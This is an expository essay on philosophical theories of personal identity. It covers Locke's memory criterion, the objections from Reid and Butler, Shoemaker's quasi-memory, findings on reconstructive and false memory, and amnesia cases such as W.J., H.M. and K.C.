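# Psychological and Narrative Accounts of Personal Identity: Memory, Habit, Conditioning and Self-Image

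## Three questions about personal identity

Philosophers who study personal identity ask what people are, what makes someone the same person throughout a life, and what makes each of us the particular sort of person we are. Plato approached the subject in the *Phaedo* through life after death. John Locke reshaped it at the end of the seventeenth century, and most philosophers who have written on it since the early twentieth century have followed him in looking for the answer in the mind. Some appeal to memory, or to beliefs and desires that continue from day to day. Others appeal to habit and upbringing, or to the story a person tells about their own life. These theories do not all answer the same question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that many discussions leave it unclear which one they address.

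An invented case helps to keep the questions apart. Nora is a 34-year-old tax lawyer. She is an atheist, ambitious, likes to drink, and makes jokes at other people's expense. One winter she starts going to a Quaker meeting, and by the following autumn she has joined. She stops drinking, leaves her firm for a legal advice charity at a third of the pay, and looks back on her earlier life with some embarrassment. Her brother, who preferred her as she was, says, "She's a different person now."

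The persistence question is what it takes for someone who exists now to exist at another time. One instance is whether the woman at the charity is the woman who used to work at the tax firm. The question also arises whenever someone points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me". An answer would explain what makes the speaker that child and not the one in the next row. It would also settle which events a person could survive.

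Nora's brother is talking about her convictions, her manner and what she cares about. His remark concerns the characterization question: which traits, values and experiences make someone the person they are? In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman complained that other philosophers had neglected this question in favour of persistence. An amnesiac who asks "Who am I?" wants to know which life is hers, while a confused adolescent who asks it already knows that and is asking the characterization question.

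The traits that define someone in this sense are usually a small selection of their traits, and the selection can change. Being a lawyer may have been central to Nora at thirty and incidental at thirty-five, although she is a lawyer at both ages. A person may not even need to have a trait to be defined by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that someone convinced he is Napoleon might define himself as an emperor, even though he isn't one.

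Suppose a surgeon tells Nora, shortly before her conversion, that she will need a painful operation in two years. She has a reason to dread it that she does not have for a stranger's operation. Philosophers use the phrase "what matters in survival" for the relation to a future person that gives one reason for self-interested concern about them. Identity is the obvious candidate, since the patient will be Nora herself. Responsibility also seems to depend on identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, we seem justified in holding someone responsible for a past action only if they are the person who did it. If Nora helped a client hide income when she was thirty, saying "I was a different person then" might get her a lighter sentence, but it will not convince a court that someone else did it. Some philosophers, most notably Derek Parfit, deny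 that identity is what matters in survival because of cases in which one person seems to continue as two.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. For example, we can be sure that Nora still exists but have little idea what now defines her.

### "She is a different person now"

The "she" in the brother's remark refers to one woman, who used to be one way and is now another. Taken literally, the remark suggests that someone else has replaced Nora, but it is true only if she still exists. If she had died and a devout stranger had moved into her flat, nobody would have said that Nora was a different person now. We can ask whether someone is still the same person, in the brother's sense, only if we already assume that she still exists.

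In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), Parfit explains the apparent paradox by distinguishing two kinds of sameness. Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, meaning one and the same thing. If we paint one of the balls red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to what it was, but it is still numerically the same ball. "She is no longer the same person" uses both notions. It means that numerically the same woman is now qualitatively different. Parfit remarks that he may expect to be a different person after his marriage, but that this does not mean marrying amounts to dying.

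Qualitative identity is the sharing of properties, and it comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, a poodle and a Great Dane have it to some extent because both are dogs, and two poodles have more of it. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. Sydney Shoemaker's *Identity & identities* finds this notion throughout everyday talk, as when someone judges that a car in the car park is hers or that the man across the room is the one she met yesterday.

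The ambiguity of "same person" has also caused trouble in psychology. The philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people a story about Phineas, a railway worker whose moral character is reversed after an iron spike is driven into his head and he has surgery. Two characters in the story argue about whether the original Phineas still exists. Readers were more inclined to side with the one who said he did not when Phineas had changed from kind to cruel than when he had changed from cruel to kind. In *One—But Not the Same* (2022), Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated the experiment with 301 people and found the same difference. But they also asked their readers to count the people in the story, leaving out the doctors and the two characters who argue. Excluding the few who answered three or more, 93 per cent of those who read about an improvement and 92 per cent of those who read about a decline answered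 one.

Their second study concerned Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car crash. Readers agreed less firmly that the patient was "still Jim" if he had lost his memories or his conscience than if his mind was unchanged. But when asked how many people there were, between 86 and 93 per cent said one in every version, and readers agreed overwhelmingly that the patient was born in Chicago, the city where Jim grew up. Both stories make it fairly plain that the patient lives, which must have made "one" the easy answer, and a poll could not settle what it takes to survive as oneself. The result is still hard to dispute as evidence about language. People withhold "same person" and "still Jim" from someone they go on treating as one individual. A name or pronoun used throughout a story, like "she" in Nora's, is a better sign of numerical identity in ordinary English than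 either phrase.

### The logic of identity

Philosophers often define numerical identity as the relation that each thing has to itself and to nothing else. The definition is circular, because "nothing else" means "nothing numerically distinct from it", so they usually pin the relation down by its logical behaviour. Two principles are enough:

- Reflexivity: x = x.
- Leibniz's Law: if x = y, then whatever is true of x is true of y.

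Symmetry and transitivity follow from reflexivity and Leibniz's Law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* notes. For symmetry, suppose that x = y. Since x is identical with x, by Leibniz's Law y is also identical with x. For transitivity, suppose that x = y and y = z. Since x is identical with y, by Leibniz's Law x is also identical with z.

Leibniz's Law is compatible with change, provided one keeps track of the dates. Nora drank at thirty and does not at thirty-five, but the lawyer at the tax firm and the woman at the charity each have both properties, drinking at thirty and being sober at thirty-five.

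Identity is transitive, so if the girl in the school photograph is the tax lawyer, and the tax lawyer is the Quaker, then the girl is the Quaker, however little they have in common. Many other relations, such as similarity, are not transitive. Nora at ten may be very like Nora at fifteen, and Nora at fifteen very like Nora at twenty, while Nora at ten and Nora at twenty are not much alike. Anyone who explains persistence by a relation between earlier and later times therefore has to check whether that relation is transitive.

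It also follows that one thing cannot be identical with two. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, illustrate this with an eight-year-old in a photograph and two adults in a living room, an academic and an entertainer. Suppose someone claims that the child is the academic and that the child is the entertainer. If both claims are true, then by symmetry the academic is the child, and by transitivity the academic is the entertainer. But the academic and the entertainer are two different people, so at least one of the claims is false. Locke similarly held that two things cannot share one beginning of existence.

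Some earlier experiments suggested that people do not treat identity as transitive. In one, most participants said that a man whom a machine had copied and sent to two planets was on both. De Freitas and Rips asked participants to imagine a duplicate of themselves, and most identified with just one of the two whenever they had any reason to prefer it. When there was no reason to prefer either copy, more participants gave answers consistent with transitivity once they understood the practical commitments, such as whether both copies would share a bedroom with the original's spouse. Even if the results had gone the other way, identity would still be transitive, because a concept that broke this rule would not be the concept of being one and the same thing.

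Peter Geach disputed the logic of identity itself, holding that nothing is ever identical with anything outright. In his view, x and y can only be the same man, the same cat and so on, and they may be the same thing of one kind while remaining distinct individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on identity concludes that his main argument fails, and most of the debate about persons assumes the classical view.

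### Conditions for persisting, and what a person is

An answer to the persistence question usually gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if nobody could persist without meeting it, and sufficient if anyone who meets it must persist. Having the same fingerprints is not necessary, because you could lose all your fingers and live, and it is not sufficient, because someone else could have prints just like yours. A court may still be right to convict Nora on her fingerprints, because they are good evidence that she is the person who committed the crime, but they are not what makes her that person.

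In a 1694 chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can think of itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. This definition is still the usual starting point. Locke distinguished a person from a man, by which he meant a human animal. The same man is one continued life in an organised body whose matter constantly changes. He thought a creature of human shape with no more reason than a cat would still be a man, and a parrot that could philosophise would be a very intelligent parrot. By his definition of a person, however, the parrot would seem to qualify and the man would not.

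Locke's definition affects how one words the persistence question. Writers commonly ask what it takes for a person at one time and a person at another to be one and the same. An embryo has neither reason nor reflection, so on Locke's definition it is not a person. The common wording therefore excludes the questions of whether Nora was ever an embryo and whether she could survive in a permanent vegetative state. A wider wording allows both: if a person exists at one time and something exists at another, under what possible circumstances are they identical? Philosophers who think that a person could not exist without being a person will see no difference between the two wordings, but that claim is substantive and others reject it.

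The answers fall into a few groups. On psychological views, you are whichever past or future being stands in the right mental relation to you, such as a future being who inherits your memories, beliefs and preferences. On bodily or animal views, you go where your body or living organism goes, whatever happens to your mind. Most animalists, who hold that each of us is a human organism, accept a view of this kind. Others believe that you last exactly as long as a single immaterial soul does. Anticriterialists deny that there are any informative necessary and sufficient conditions for persistence, and treat mental and physical continuity only as evidence of it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* (2017) lists narrative accounts among the more recent additions.

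Nora's conversion doesn't help us decide between these candidates. She has kept her body and her memories, and if she has a soul, we have no reason to think she has exchanged it. Nearly all ordinary lives are like this, so philosophers have had to invent cases, often involving brain transplants or teleporters, in which a person keeps one candidate and loses another. Some object that our concept of a person depends on ordinary facts, and that we should not expect it to apply once we imagine those facts away. Parfit agrees but still uses such cases, because he thinks they can reveal "not what the truth is, but what we believe".

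### Person stages

A "person stage" is a person as they are during one short stretch of time. The term lets us discuss someone in these cases at a particular time without prejudging who they are at other times. Nora at thirty is one stage and Nora at thirty-five is another, and we can ask how the two must be related for both to belong to one person. Using the term this way doesn't commit us to a view about what Nora consists of.

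Some philosophers take talk of person stages literally. For David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, a person stage is a physical object that walks, talks and has beliefs, much as a person does, but begins abruptly and soon ends. A person is a long series of such stages, joined in the right way, and has them as parts, much as a football match has its first half. Lewis's argument starts from the possibility that a single stage could appear out of thin air and then vanish. If that is possible, so is a succession of stages, each picking up exactly where the last left off, and so is a whole world of stages that matches ours in its local qualities at every point and in its causal relations. Lewis holds that there is nothing more to a world than these qualities and relations. The world of stages would then be exactly like ours, so ours is also a world of stages. He did not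 expect doubters to accept his premises, and someone who thinks that a lasting person is something over and above the distribution of local qualities and their causal relations will reject his claim that a world contains nothing more.

Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, goes further and identifies each of us with a momentary stage, so that "Nora once drank" is true because an earlier stage, suitably related to the present one, drank. Endurantists, by contrast, hold that Nora is wholly present at every moment of her life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts*, they do not accept talk of a person's parts that leaves out when she has them, which is the sense in which yesterday's Nora would be a part of Nora. For them, "Nora at thirty" can only describe how Nora was when she was thirty.

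## Memory as the basis of identity

### Locke on consciousness

In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of the *Essay*, Locke argues that what makes something the same over time depends on what kind of thing it is. A mass of matter becomes a different mass if it loses a single atom. An oak remains the same oak as it grows and loses branches, even though its matter changes. Like a horse, it lasts as long as its life continues. Locke holds that a person's ability to think of itself as itself at different times depends on consciousness, the awareness of our own thinking that always accompanies it. He concludes that a person reaches as far back as this consciousness does. Someone who can "repeat the idea of any past action with the same consciousness" they had of it at first is the person who did it.

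On this view, memory determines who someone is, rather than body or soul. Locke imagines a prince's soul entering the body of a cobbler, whose own soul has just left, and bringing with it the prince's consciousness of his past. Locke says the resulting person is the same person as the prince and is accountable only for what the prince did. That person is still the same man, or human animal, as the cobbler, and everyone else would take him for the cobbler.

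In that story the soul and the consciousness move together, so Locke uses other cases to separate them. He had once met a man who believed he had the soul of Socrates. Locke argues that even if the man was right, he was not the same person as Socrates, because he was conscious of nothing Socrates did or thought. If consciousness could pass from one soul to another, two souls might make one person. Locke also imagines two consciousnesses sharing one body, one by day and the other by night, with no access to each other. He thinks they would be two people, as distinct as Socrates and Plato.

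Much of the chapter is about reward and punishment. Locke calls "person" a "forensic term", one that assigns actions to whoever must answer for them. If he were as conscious of having seen Noah's flood as he was of having seen the Thames overflow the previous winter, he would be the same person who saw both. He would also be as accountable for an act he was conscious of having done a thousand years ago as for one he had just done. Locke holds that people are not accountable for acts they are not conscious of. Punishing the waking Socrates for thoughts he had in his sleep, and was never conscious of when awake, would be like punishing one twin for what the other did.

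Courts nevertheless punish people for what they did when drunk, even if they remember none of it. Locke explains that the prosecution can prove the act, but the defendant cannot prove that he was unconscious of it. God will know on the day of judgment, and Locke thinks it reasonable to expect that nobody will then have to answer for what he knows nothing of. Suppose Nora helped a client hide income and then permanently forgot doing so. Locke would have to say that a court that convicted her was punishing the same human being who committed the crime, but a different person. Few people would accept this, because forgetting a crime does not seem to change who committed it.

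Reid and many later readers took Locke's "consciousness" of the past to be memory, but historians still disagree about whether it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* reports Margaret Atherton's objection that people are conscious even when they are recalling nothing, so consciousness cannot simply be memory. On her reading, a single centre of consciousness continues in a person much as a single life continues in an animal. Kenneth Winkler reads Locke as saying that a person extends to whatever past acts her consciousness presents to her as her own.

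Weinberg (2011), in *Locke on Personal Identity*, objects that neither reading gives God a sufficient basis for deciding whom to punish. People forget things for which they deserve punishment, and God could restore the missing memories only if some further fact determined which memories belonged to whom. She finds that fact in a passage where Locke speaks of a "continued consciousness" that has duration, and takes him to mean something that continues to exist through gaps in a person's memory.

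Locke's remarks on error support her. He allows that a mind might represent another agent's act as its own, and he trusts God's goodness not to let anyone be rewarded or punished through such a "fatal error". If seeming to have done something were enough to make someone the person who did it, there would be no error for God to prevent.

### Reid's officer

The theory that later philosophers attacked and repaired under Locke's name is in any case a theory about memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal identity calls it the memory criterion, and it comes to this:

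Necessarily, a person x at one time and a person y at a later time are the same person if and only if y can, at the later time, remember an experience x had at the earlier time.

The phrase "if and only if" makes memory both necessary and sufficient for identity. The word "can" means that Nora does not have to be thinking about her schooldays to be the girl in the photograph, as long as she could recall something of them. The criterion concerns what psychologists call episodic memory, such as remembering one's tenth birthday party, because only that is memory of something one lived through. Psychologists distinguish it from semantic memory, such as remembering that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and procedural memory, such as remembering how to ride a bicycle.

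Thomas Reid published the best-known objection in 1785, though Berkeley had made a similar point before him. In Reid's story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* quotes in full, a boy gets a flogging at school for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer and captures an enemy standard in his first campaign, and late in life he becomes a general. When he took the standard he remembered the flogging. As a general he remembers taking the standard but has completely lost the memory of the flogging. The memory criterion then leads to a contradiction:

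1. The officer can remember the boy's flogging. Memory is sufficient for identity, so the officer is the boy.
2. The general can remember the officer's taking the standard. Memory is sufficient for identity, so the general is the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, so the general is the boy.
4. The general cannot remember the boy's experiences. Memory is necessary for identity, so the general is not the boy.

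Reid mentions only the flogging, so a defender of the memory account might reply that the general could still remember some other part of the boy's day. The encyclopedia's version, about a student and her library fine, easily closes this gap because the old woman in it has forgotten her youth altogether.

Locke could accept line 4 by itself, since he says that someone who has irretrievably forgotten part of his life is the same man, but not the same person, as the one who lived it. Accepting it does not help him, because lines 1 and 2 still lead to line 3. The rarity of such forgetting does not help him either, because the criterion is supposed to hold necessarily, so one possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

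### Why a chain is transitive

The contradiction arises because identity is transitive and remembering is not. According to Weinberg, philosophers avoided it in the early 1950s by letting memory connect people indirectly. *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* says that, on the resulting view, identity can arise from overlapping strands of memory.

Two person stages are directly linked if one can remember an experience that the other had. A chain joins two stages if a finite series of stages runs from one to the other, with each stage directly linked to the next. Under the revised criterion, two stages belong to the same person if and only if a chain joins them.

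This relation is transitive. If one chain joins A to B and another joins B to C, together they form a chain from A to C. For example, the chains A, P, B and B, Q, C combine to form the series A, P, B, Q, C. Every pair of neighbours in this series was already a pair of neighbours in one of the shorter chains, so every pair has a direct link and the series is a chain. The same reasoning works for chains of any length.

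Direct links are not transitive. If A has a direct link to B, and B has one to C, A need not have a direct link to C. In the same way, the general is linked to the boy only through the officer. On the revised criterion, that chain is enough to make the general the same person as the boy, so line 4 of Reid's argument no longer follows. The chain must pass through the officer at a time when he could still remember the flogging, but in Reid's story he could.

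Since identity is symmetrical, a chain of memories may run forwards as well as backwards in time. Suppose Nora insults the host of a party while so drunk that she can never afterwards recall any of it. She could still remember her school at the party, and she can remember it the next morning. A chain therefore runs from the morning back to her schooldays and forward again to the party, which makes her the same person who insulted the host. The repair thus avoids the contradiction in the memory theory by dropping Locke's claim that we answer only for what we are conscious of having done.

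### Butler's circle

The other classic objection applies to chains of memories as much as to single ones. In his 1736 dissertation *Of personal Identity*, Butler objected that being conscious of one's identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute" that identity, just as knowledge depends on a truth and does not create it. Ayers points out that Leibniz had said much the same earlier. If Nora knows that she paid a bill, her knowing it doesn't make it true. Butler thought that remembering an action likewise tells us that we did it, and that we would have done it even if we had forgotten. He took identity to be indefinable, like equality. He thought we recognise it immediately when we compare ourselves now with ourselves twenty years ago, and that attempts to define it only confuse us.

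Philosophers now usually discuss a more exact argument under Butler's name. It depends on what "remember" means:

1. Seeming to remember an experience does not make someone the person who had it. A man who is convinced that he is Napoleon may seem to remember Austerlitz.
2. The memory criterion must therefore require genuine memory.
3. Nobody genuinely remembers having an experience unless she had it herself.
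4. To say that the woman at the charity remembers the tax lawyer's experiences is therefore already to say that she is the tax lawyer.
5. The criterion therefore explains identity by means of identity.

Lengthening the chain does not help, because every link relies on line 3. But the argument threatens only the claim that memory is sufficient for personal identity. The claim that one could not survive without being able to remember anything is still informative, whether or not it is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Some philosophers also doubt that the circle is unavoidable. Wiggins, in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness*, advised looking very critically at any attempt to prove that it is. He was even more sceptical of the view that memory of experience is not an essential part of the concept of a person.

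### Quasi-memory

The usual answer to Butler comes from Shoemaker's *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970). Shoemaker accepts that a person can remember an event only if she was aware of it at the time, and calls this the previous awareness condition. But the condition might only reflect how we use the word "remember". To find out, he defines a relation that omits it.

When someone remembers an event, her present state of mind corresponds to a past experience of that event, and she knows what happened without working it out from diaries or photographs. Shoemaker asks whether there could be knowledge of this kind, which he calls quasi-memory, in which the past experience may have been anyone's. Someone who claims to quasi-remember an event implies only that somebody was aware of it at the time, not that she herself was, as she would if she claimed to remember it. Ordinary remembering is the special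 case in which the experience was one's own, and Shoemaker thinks every quasi-memory in our world is of that sort.

Correspondence to a past experience is not enough to make a mental image a memory. Suppose Nora has entirely forgotten falling into a pond when she was six, and a hypnotist who has never heard of the pond happens to plant a matching scene in her mind. The scene is accurate by luck, and she does not remember the fall. Shoemaker therefore assumes, while admitting that this is controversial, that the past experience must also have caused the memory in an appropriate way. The words "in an appropriate way" exclude indirect causes. If Nora had written about the fall in a diary, forgotten it, and then pictured the scene while reading, the fall would have caused her mental picture, but the picture would not be a memory of it. The experience must cause the memory in the way it ordinarily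 does, presumably through some lasting trace in the brain.

With the causal condition added, a quasi-memory is an apparent memory caused in the right way by a past experience, whoever had that experience. The definition does not mention identity, so a theorist can use chains of quasi-memories to explain identity without circularity, and then define memory as quasi-memory of one's own experiences. The order matters because, as Shoemaker warns, defining memory in terms of identity and then identity in terms of memory is viciously circular. According to Roache (2006), from a quasi-memory of doing something, I can infer only that somebody did it, and whether that person was me depends on what identity consists in.

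Suppose a stranger called Tomas once crossed Lisbon harbour at dawn, and surgeons copy his memory trace of the crossing into Nora's brain. She now seems to recall the cold rail and the smell of diesel, although she has never been to Portugal. By the definition, she quasi-remembers Tomas's crossing, but that does not make her Tomas. The original criterion required only one remembered experience, which was harmless as long as only a person's own experiences could count. Because quasi-memories can be of anyone's experiences, a theory that relies on them must require many more than one.

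John McDowell thinks the case hides a deeper difficulty, and he builds on an argument by Gareth Evans that starts from a feature of memory Shoemaker had described. If I remember John shouting at a rally, I may remember the shouting perfectly and be wrong only in thinking that it was John. If I remember shouting myself, I may misremember what happened, but I cannot remember the shouting fully and accurately and be wrong only about who did it. (There are exceptions, such as remembering someone blushing in a mirror and taking him for myself.) Evans concluded that what memory presents is always first-personal. Nora would seem to recall her own crossing, rather than one by some unspecified passenger, and she would be wrong. Quasi-memory would then produce illusions about one's own past, and we could understand it only as memory that has gone wrong. McDowell argues that theories built on it are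 therefore still open to an objection like Butler's. In *Further thoughts on memory*, Bernecker (2011) draws a related conclusion about first-person memories copied when one person divides into two. He argues that they are inaccurate and so do not count as quasi-memories.

In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit answers that McDowell asks for too much in wanting an account of mental continuity that is intelligible independently of personal identity. Parfit's theory requires only that we can describe the continuity of a mental life without assuming that the experiences in it belong to one person, and Shoemaker has shown how to do that.

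Parfit seems to be right that a theory of what identity consists in can do without this and needs only the causal path from an experience to a later apparent memory. Nobody could understand what a fake Vermeer is without having heard of Vermeer, but a chemist can describe the paint on one without mentioning him. Similarly, even if we can grasp what such a state is like only through ordinary memory, a neurologist could in principle follow the causal path before anyone had settled whose experience and memory they were. If so, quasi-memory breaks Butler's circle. McDowell's argument still casts doubt on Shoemaker's description of quasi-memory as a kind of knowledge, because Nora would learn about the harbour only after somebody told her about the operation.

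The first-person content of a memory may also be separable from the rest of it. The patient R.B. could recall events from his life without any sense that they were his own, which is some evidence for this. Buford's *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) criticises McDowell on other grounds, using Annalisa Coliva's distinction between two types of immunity to misidentification.

### Memory as reconstruction

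The causal condition fits most easily with the idea that an experience leaves something behind and that remembering brings it back. Reid thought memory preserves our original grasp of an event. Locke called memory a storehouse, but added that ideas are nowhere when nobody is having them, and that the mind merely has the ability to revive them and "as it were paint them anew on it self". Reid objected that the mind would already have to remember the original to copy it.

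Psychological research has on the whole supported the view that people reconstruct their memories when they recall them. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett asked English readers to retell a Native American story at increasing intervals. They dropped what they found strange and made the rest more familiar, so that canoes became boats. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of childhood events supplied by relatives, and an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter came to say they remembered all or part of the invented event. When Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 123 people, they put the figure at 35 per cent.

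A false memory of an invented event, such as getting lost, poses little problem for the quasi-memory theory. No experience of getting lost caused the apparent memory, so it is not a quasi-memory and does not link the person to anyone. False memories are harder to accommodate on Winkler's reading of Locke, which holds that a person includes whatever her consciousness reveals as hers, because a false memory can feel just like a true one.

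Ordinary memories are harder to classify. Suppose that Nora does remember the pond after all. The shock of the cold water comes from the fall itself, but the red coat comes from a photograph, and her father's shouting comes from a story her brother tells at Christmas. Whether an experience caused an apparent memory in the right way then looks like a matter of degree. Defenders can require the experience to contribute enough, but any cut-off they choose will look arbitrary, and whether Nora is the girl who fell in does not seem to be a matter of degree.

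Some philosophers would give up the causal condition. In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), Kourken Michaelian argues that to remember is to imagine one's past using a reliable system, and that the remembered experience need not contribute anything to the result. Others still side with C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, whose 1966 paper *Remembering* persuaded Shoemaker that the link is causal. If Michaelian is right, a person could remember an event with no causal path back to her experience of it. Memory theorists could still stipulate that only apparent memories with such a path count towards identity. But they could no longer base that requirement simply on what remembering is, and they would have to explain why the path matters so much.

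However, the evidence does less harm to the theory than it may seem to, because the theory does not require memories to be copies. Shoemaker rejected the view that remembering consists in having an image or other mental representation of the past. He also allowed that a memory may be too vague to show whether the person saw an event or only heard about it. For him, it is enough that the present state depends on the past experience and corresponds to it in some way, and a reconstructed memory can meet both conditions.

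### Dreamless sleep

Even if memory were perfectly accurate, some periods of life would leave nothing to remember. Suppose Nora sleeps without dreaming from two o'clock until four. She has no experiences then that she could later remember or quasi-remember, and she cannot recall anything while asleep. No memory therefore connects the sleeper, directly or through a chain of other memories, with any other stage of Nora's life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if identity requires such a connection, then, absurdly, you did not exist during any period of unconsciousness, and whoever slept in your bed last night was not you.

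Locke and his defender Catharine Trotter Cockburn both discuss whether the person who wakes is the person who went to bed. Locke says that a night's sleep between two actions no more makes two persons than a change of clothes makes two men. In 1702 Cockburn answered a pamphleteer who complained that on Locke's principles we would "awake with new souls each morning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she replied that a body which stops moving does not become a new body when it starts again. Memory theorists can say that Nora is the same person in the morning because she remembers the evening, but they still have to say who was in the bed at three in the morning. If it was nobody, or somebody else, then Nora goes out of existence most nights and comes back, which is hard to reconcile with Locke's principle that one thing cannot have two beginnings. Reid made a related complaint,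 that identity requires something with a continued existence and that thoughts and memories come and go.

Early childhood raises a similar difficulty. Chains of overlapping memories can connect Nora to a time before her earliest memory, because as a toddler she may have remembered the previous week. But they can't reach back to before she could remember anything. In *The Memory Criterion and the Problem of Backward Causation*, Hershenov (2007) argues that the criterion also leads to backward causation, and that it either gives a person more than one origin or leaves several overlapping people where we thought there was one. He denies that replacing direct connections with overlapping chains avoids these results.

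If "can remember" means only that someone has not lost the ability to remember, then Nora can remember her school at three o'clock while she is asleep, just as a sleeping pianist can still play the piano. This would link the sleeper to the schoolgirl, and through her to the woman who wakes up. But the link would depend on stored memories that last through the night without anyone being conscious of them. Nora's beliefs and preferences last in the same way, and it would be arbitrary to count her memories and ignore the rest. Most defenders of psychological theories have therefore moved from memory to the wider relation of psychological continuity.

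## What amnesia and dementia do to identity

Amnesia provides real cases for testing the memory theory. It typically damages episodic memory but spares much of semantic memory, including facts patients know about themselves. Psychologists have studied a few of these patients closely and refer to them by their initials.

### Knowing one's own character

Early in 1995 an 18-year-old American student, W.J., fell and hit her head in the first week of her second term at college. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom reported in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (1996) that five days later she could not recall any events from the previous six or seven months, which included her whole first term. She still knew which classes she had taken and the names of her teachers and friends. The researchers read her 24 common words, such as "car" and "lonely", and asked her to describe an event from the past six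 months that each word brought to mind, but she could not think of any. Three students of about her age with normal memories recalled events for 96 per cent of the words. W.J. recovered her memory of the time before the fall within about a month.

Because the amnesia was temporary, the researchers could compare how she described herself with and without those memories. She rated how well 80 adjectives had described her since she came to college, once during the amnesia and once after it. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, compared with 0.78 for women with no memory loss. Her ratings during the amnesia correlated at 0.65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as for the couples in the comparison group. She accepted 19 adjectives with unflattering overtones, such as "boring", and rejected 8 flattering ones, so she was not simply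 flattering herself.

However, she might have been describing herself as she was in high school, which she could still partly remember. The researchers had therefore also asked her, during the amnesia, to rate her high-school self. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.53 with the ratings she gave her college self after recovering. Klein and colleagues conclude that, while amnesic, she knew something about her college self that she could not have learned from her high-school years. This is the least secure step in the study, since the difference between 0.53 and 0.74 was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in one direction and is easier to pass. The researchers also admit that W.J. may have relied on older memories, or that some of the adjectives may have revived recent ones.

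The case is compatible with the memory theory as an account of persistence, at least if the theory allows chains of memories. While she was amnesic, W.J. could remember some of her schooldays, and so could the student she had been the previous autumn. A chain therefore runs from the patient back to the schoolgirl and forward again to the student. W.J. also seems to have kept an answer to the characterization question, since she knew what she was like even though she couldn't recall the recent occasions on which she had shown it.

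A chain of memories can also connect the stages of a person's life when memory is much more damaged. In *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, Klein and Nichols (2012) discuss H.M., who could not form new episodic memories after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953. He still enjoyed telling people about the guns he had owned as a boy. On a Tuesday, H.M. could remember nothing of Monday, but he could remember his boyhood on both days, and that is enough to link the two.

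### Losing every memory of one's life

In 1981, when K.C. was about thirty, a motorcycle accident permanently destroyed his ability to recall anything he had experienced, before or after it. If personal identity requires a chain of episodic memories, the person who left hospital was not the person who had set out on the motorcycle. Locke could say that the same man survived as a different person. But he would have to say much the same every morning, because K.C. woke up remembering nothing of the day before. K.C. could keep a question in mind for a short time. If that counts as remembering, a chain might run through his waking day, but it would still break whenever he slept without dreaming.

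K.C. did know many facts about his life, including when he was born, that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. The psychologist Endel Tulving twice asked him which adjectives on a list described him, and asked his mother to describe him with the same list. According to Klein and colleagues, K.C.'s two sets of answers agreed with each other 78 per cent of the time and with his mother's 73 per cent of the time, though chance would produce some of this agreement.

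Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, report that before his accident K.C. had been something of a daredevil, who drank and worked as a roadie for rock bands. Afterwards he was calm and quiet, and he described himself that way. He could not have kept this description from before the accident, and he had no remembered episodes to infer it from. It seems that people without episodic memory can learn what they are like, as well as retain what they had already learned.

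Tulving also asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. K.C. was silent for fifteen seconds, then said he didn't know. Asked to describe his state of mind when he tried to think about it, he said, "Blank, I guess." Craver and colleagues argue that such patients do not live in a permanent present, as some researchers had concluded from answers like this. K.C. could explain that the future consists of events that haven't happened yet, and that he could change it "by doing different things" but could not change the past. He put 10 of 15 events from his first thirty years in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he did not know about. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest one per cent for living for present pleasure, and one of his highest scores was for attention to the future.

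K.C.'s choices matched what he said. Most people will accept less money to have it sooner, and the longer the wait, the more they will give up to avoid it. Psychologists measure this tendency by offering choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. With rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays of up to ten years, K.C.'s willingness to wait was well within the range of 18 people without amnesia. He did not take the early reward nearly every time, as a man stuck in the present should, or the larger one every time, as a man to whom time meant nothing should.

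Another test used the Allais paradox. Many people change their preference between two gambles when one option becomes nearly certain, although standard decision theory implies that this should not matter. One explanation is that they expect to regret turning down a sure thing. K.C. changed his preferences as much as other people did, which Craver and colleagues treat as some evidence that he was sensitive to future regret. This evidence is weak, because both he and other people may simply have found certainty attractive. In conversation he could explain what regret is, but could not think of anything that he, his mother or Richard Nixon might regret.

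Imagining the future may still affect the choices of people who can do it. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a later experiment in which researchers prompted people to imagine spending a future reward. Healthy people then became more willing to wait for it, unlike patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

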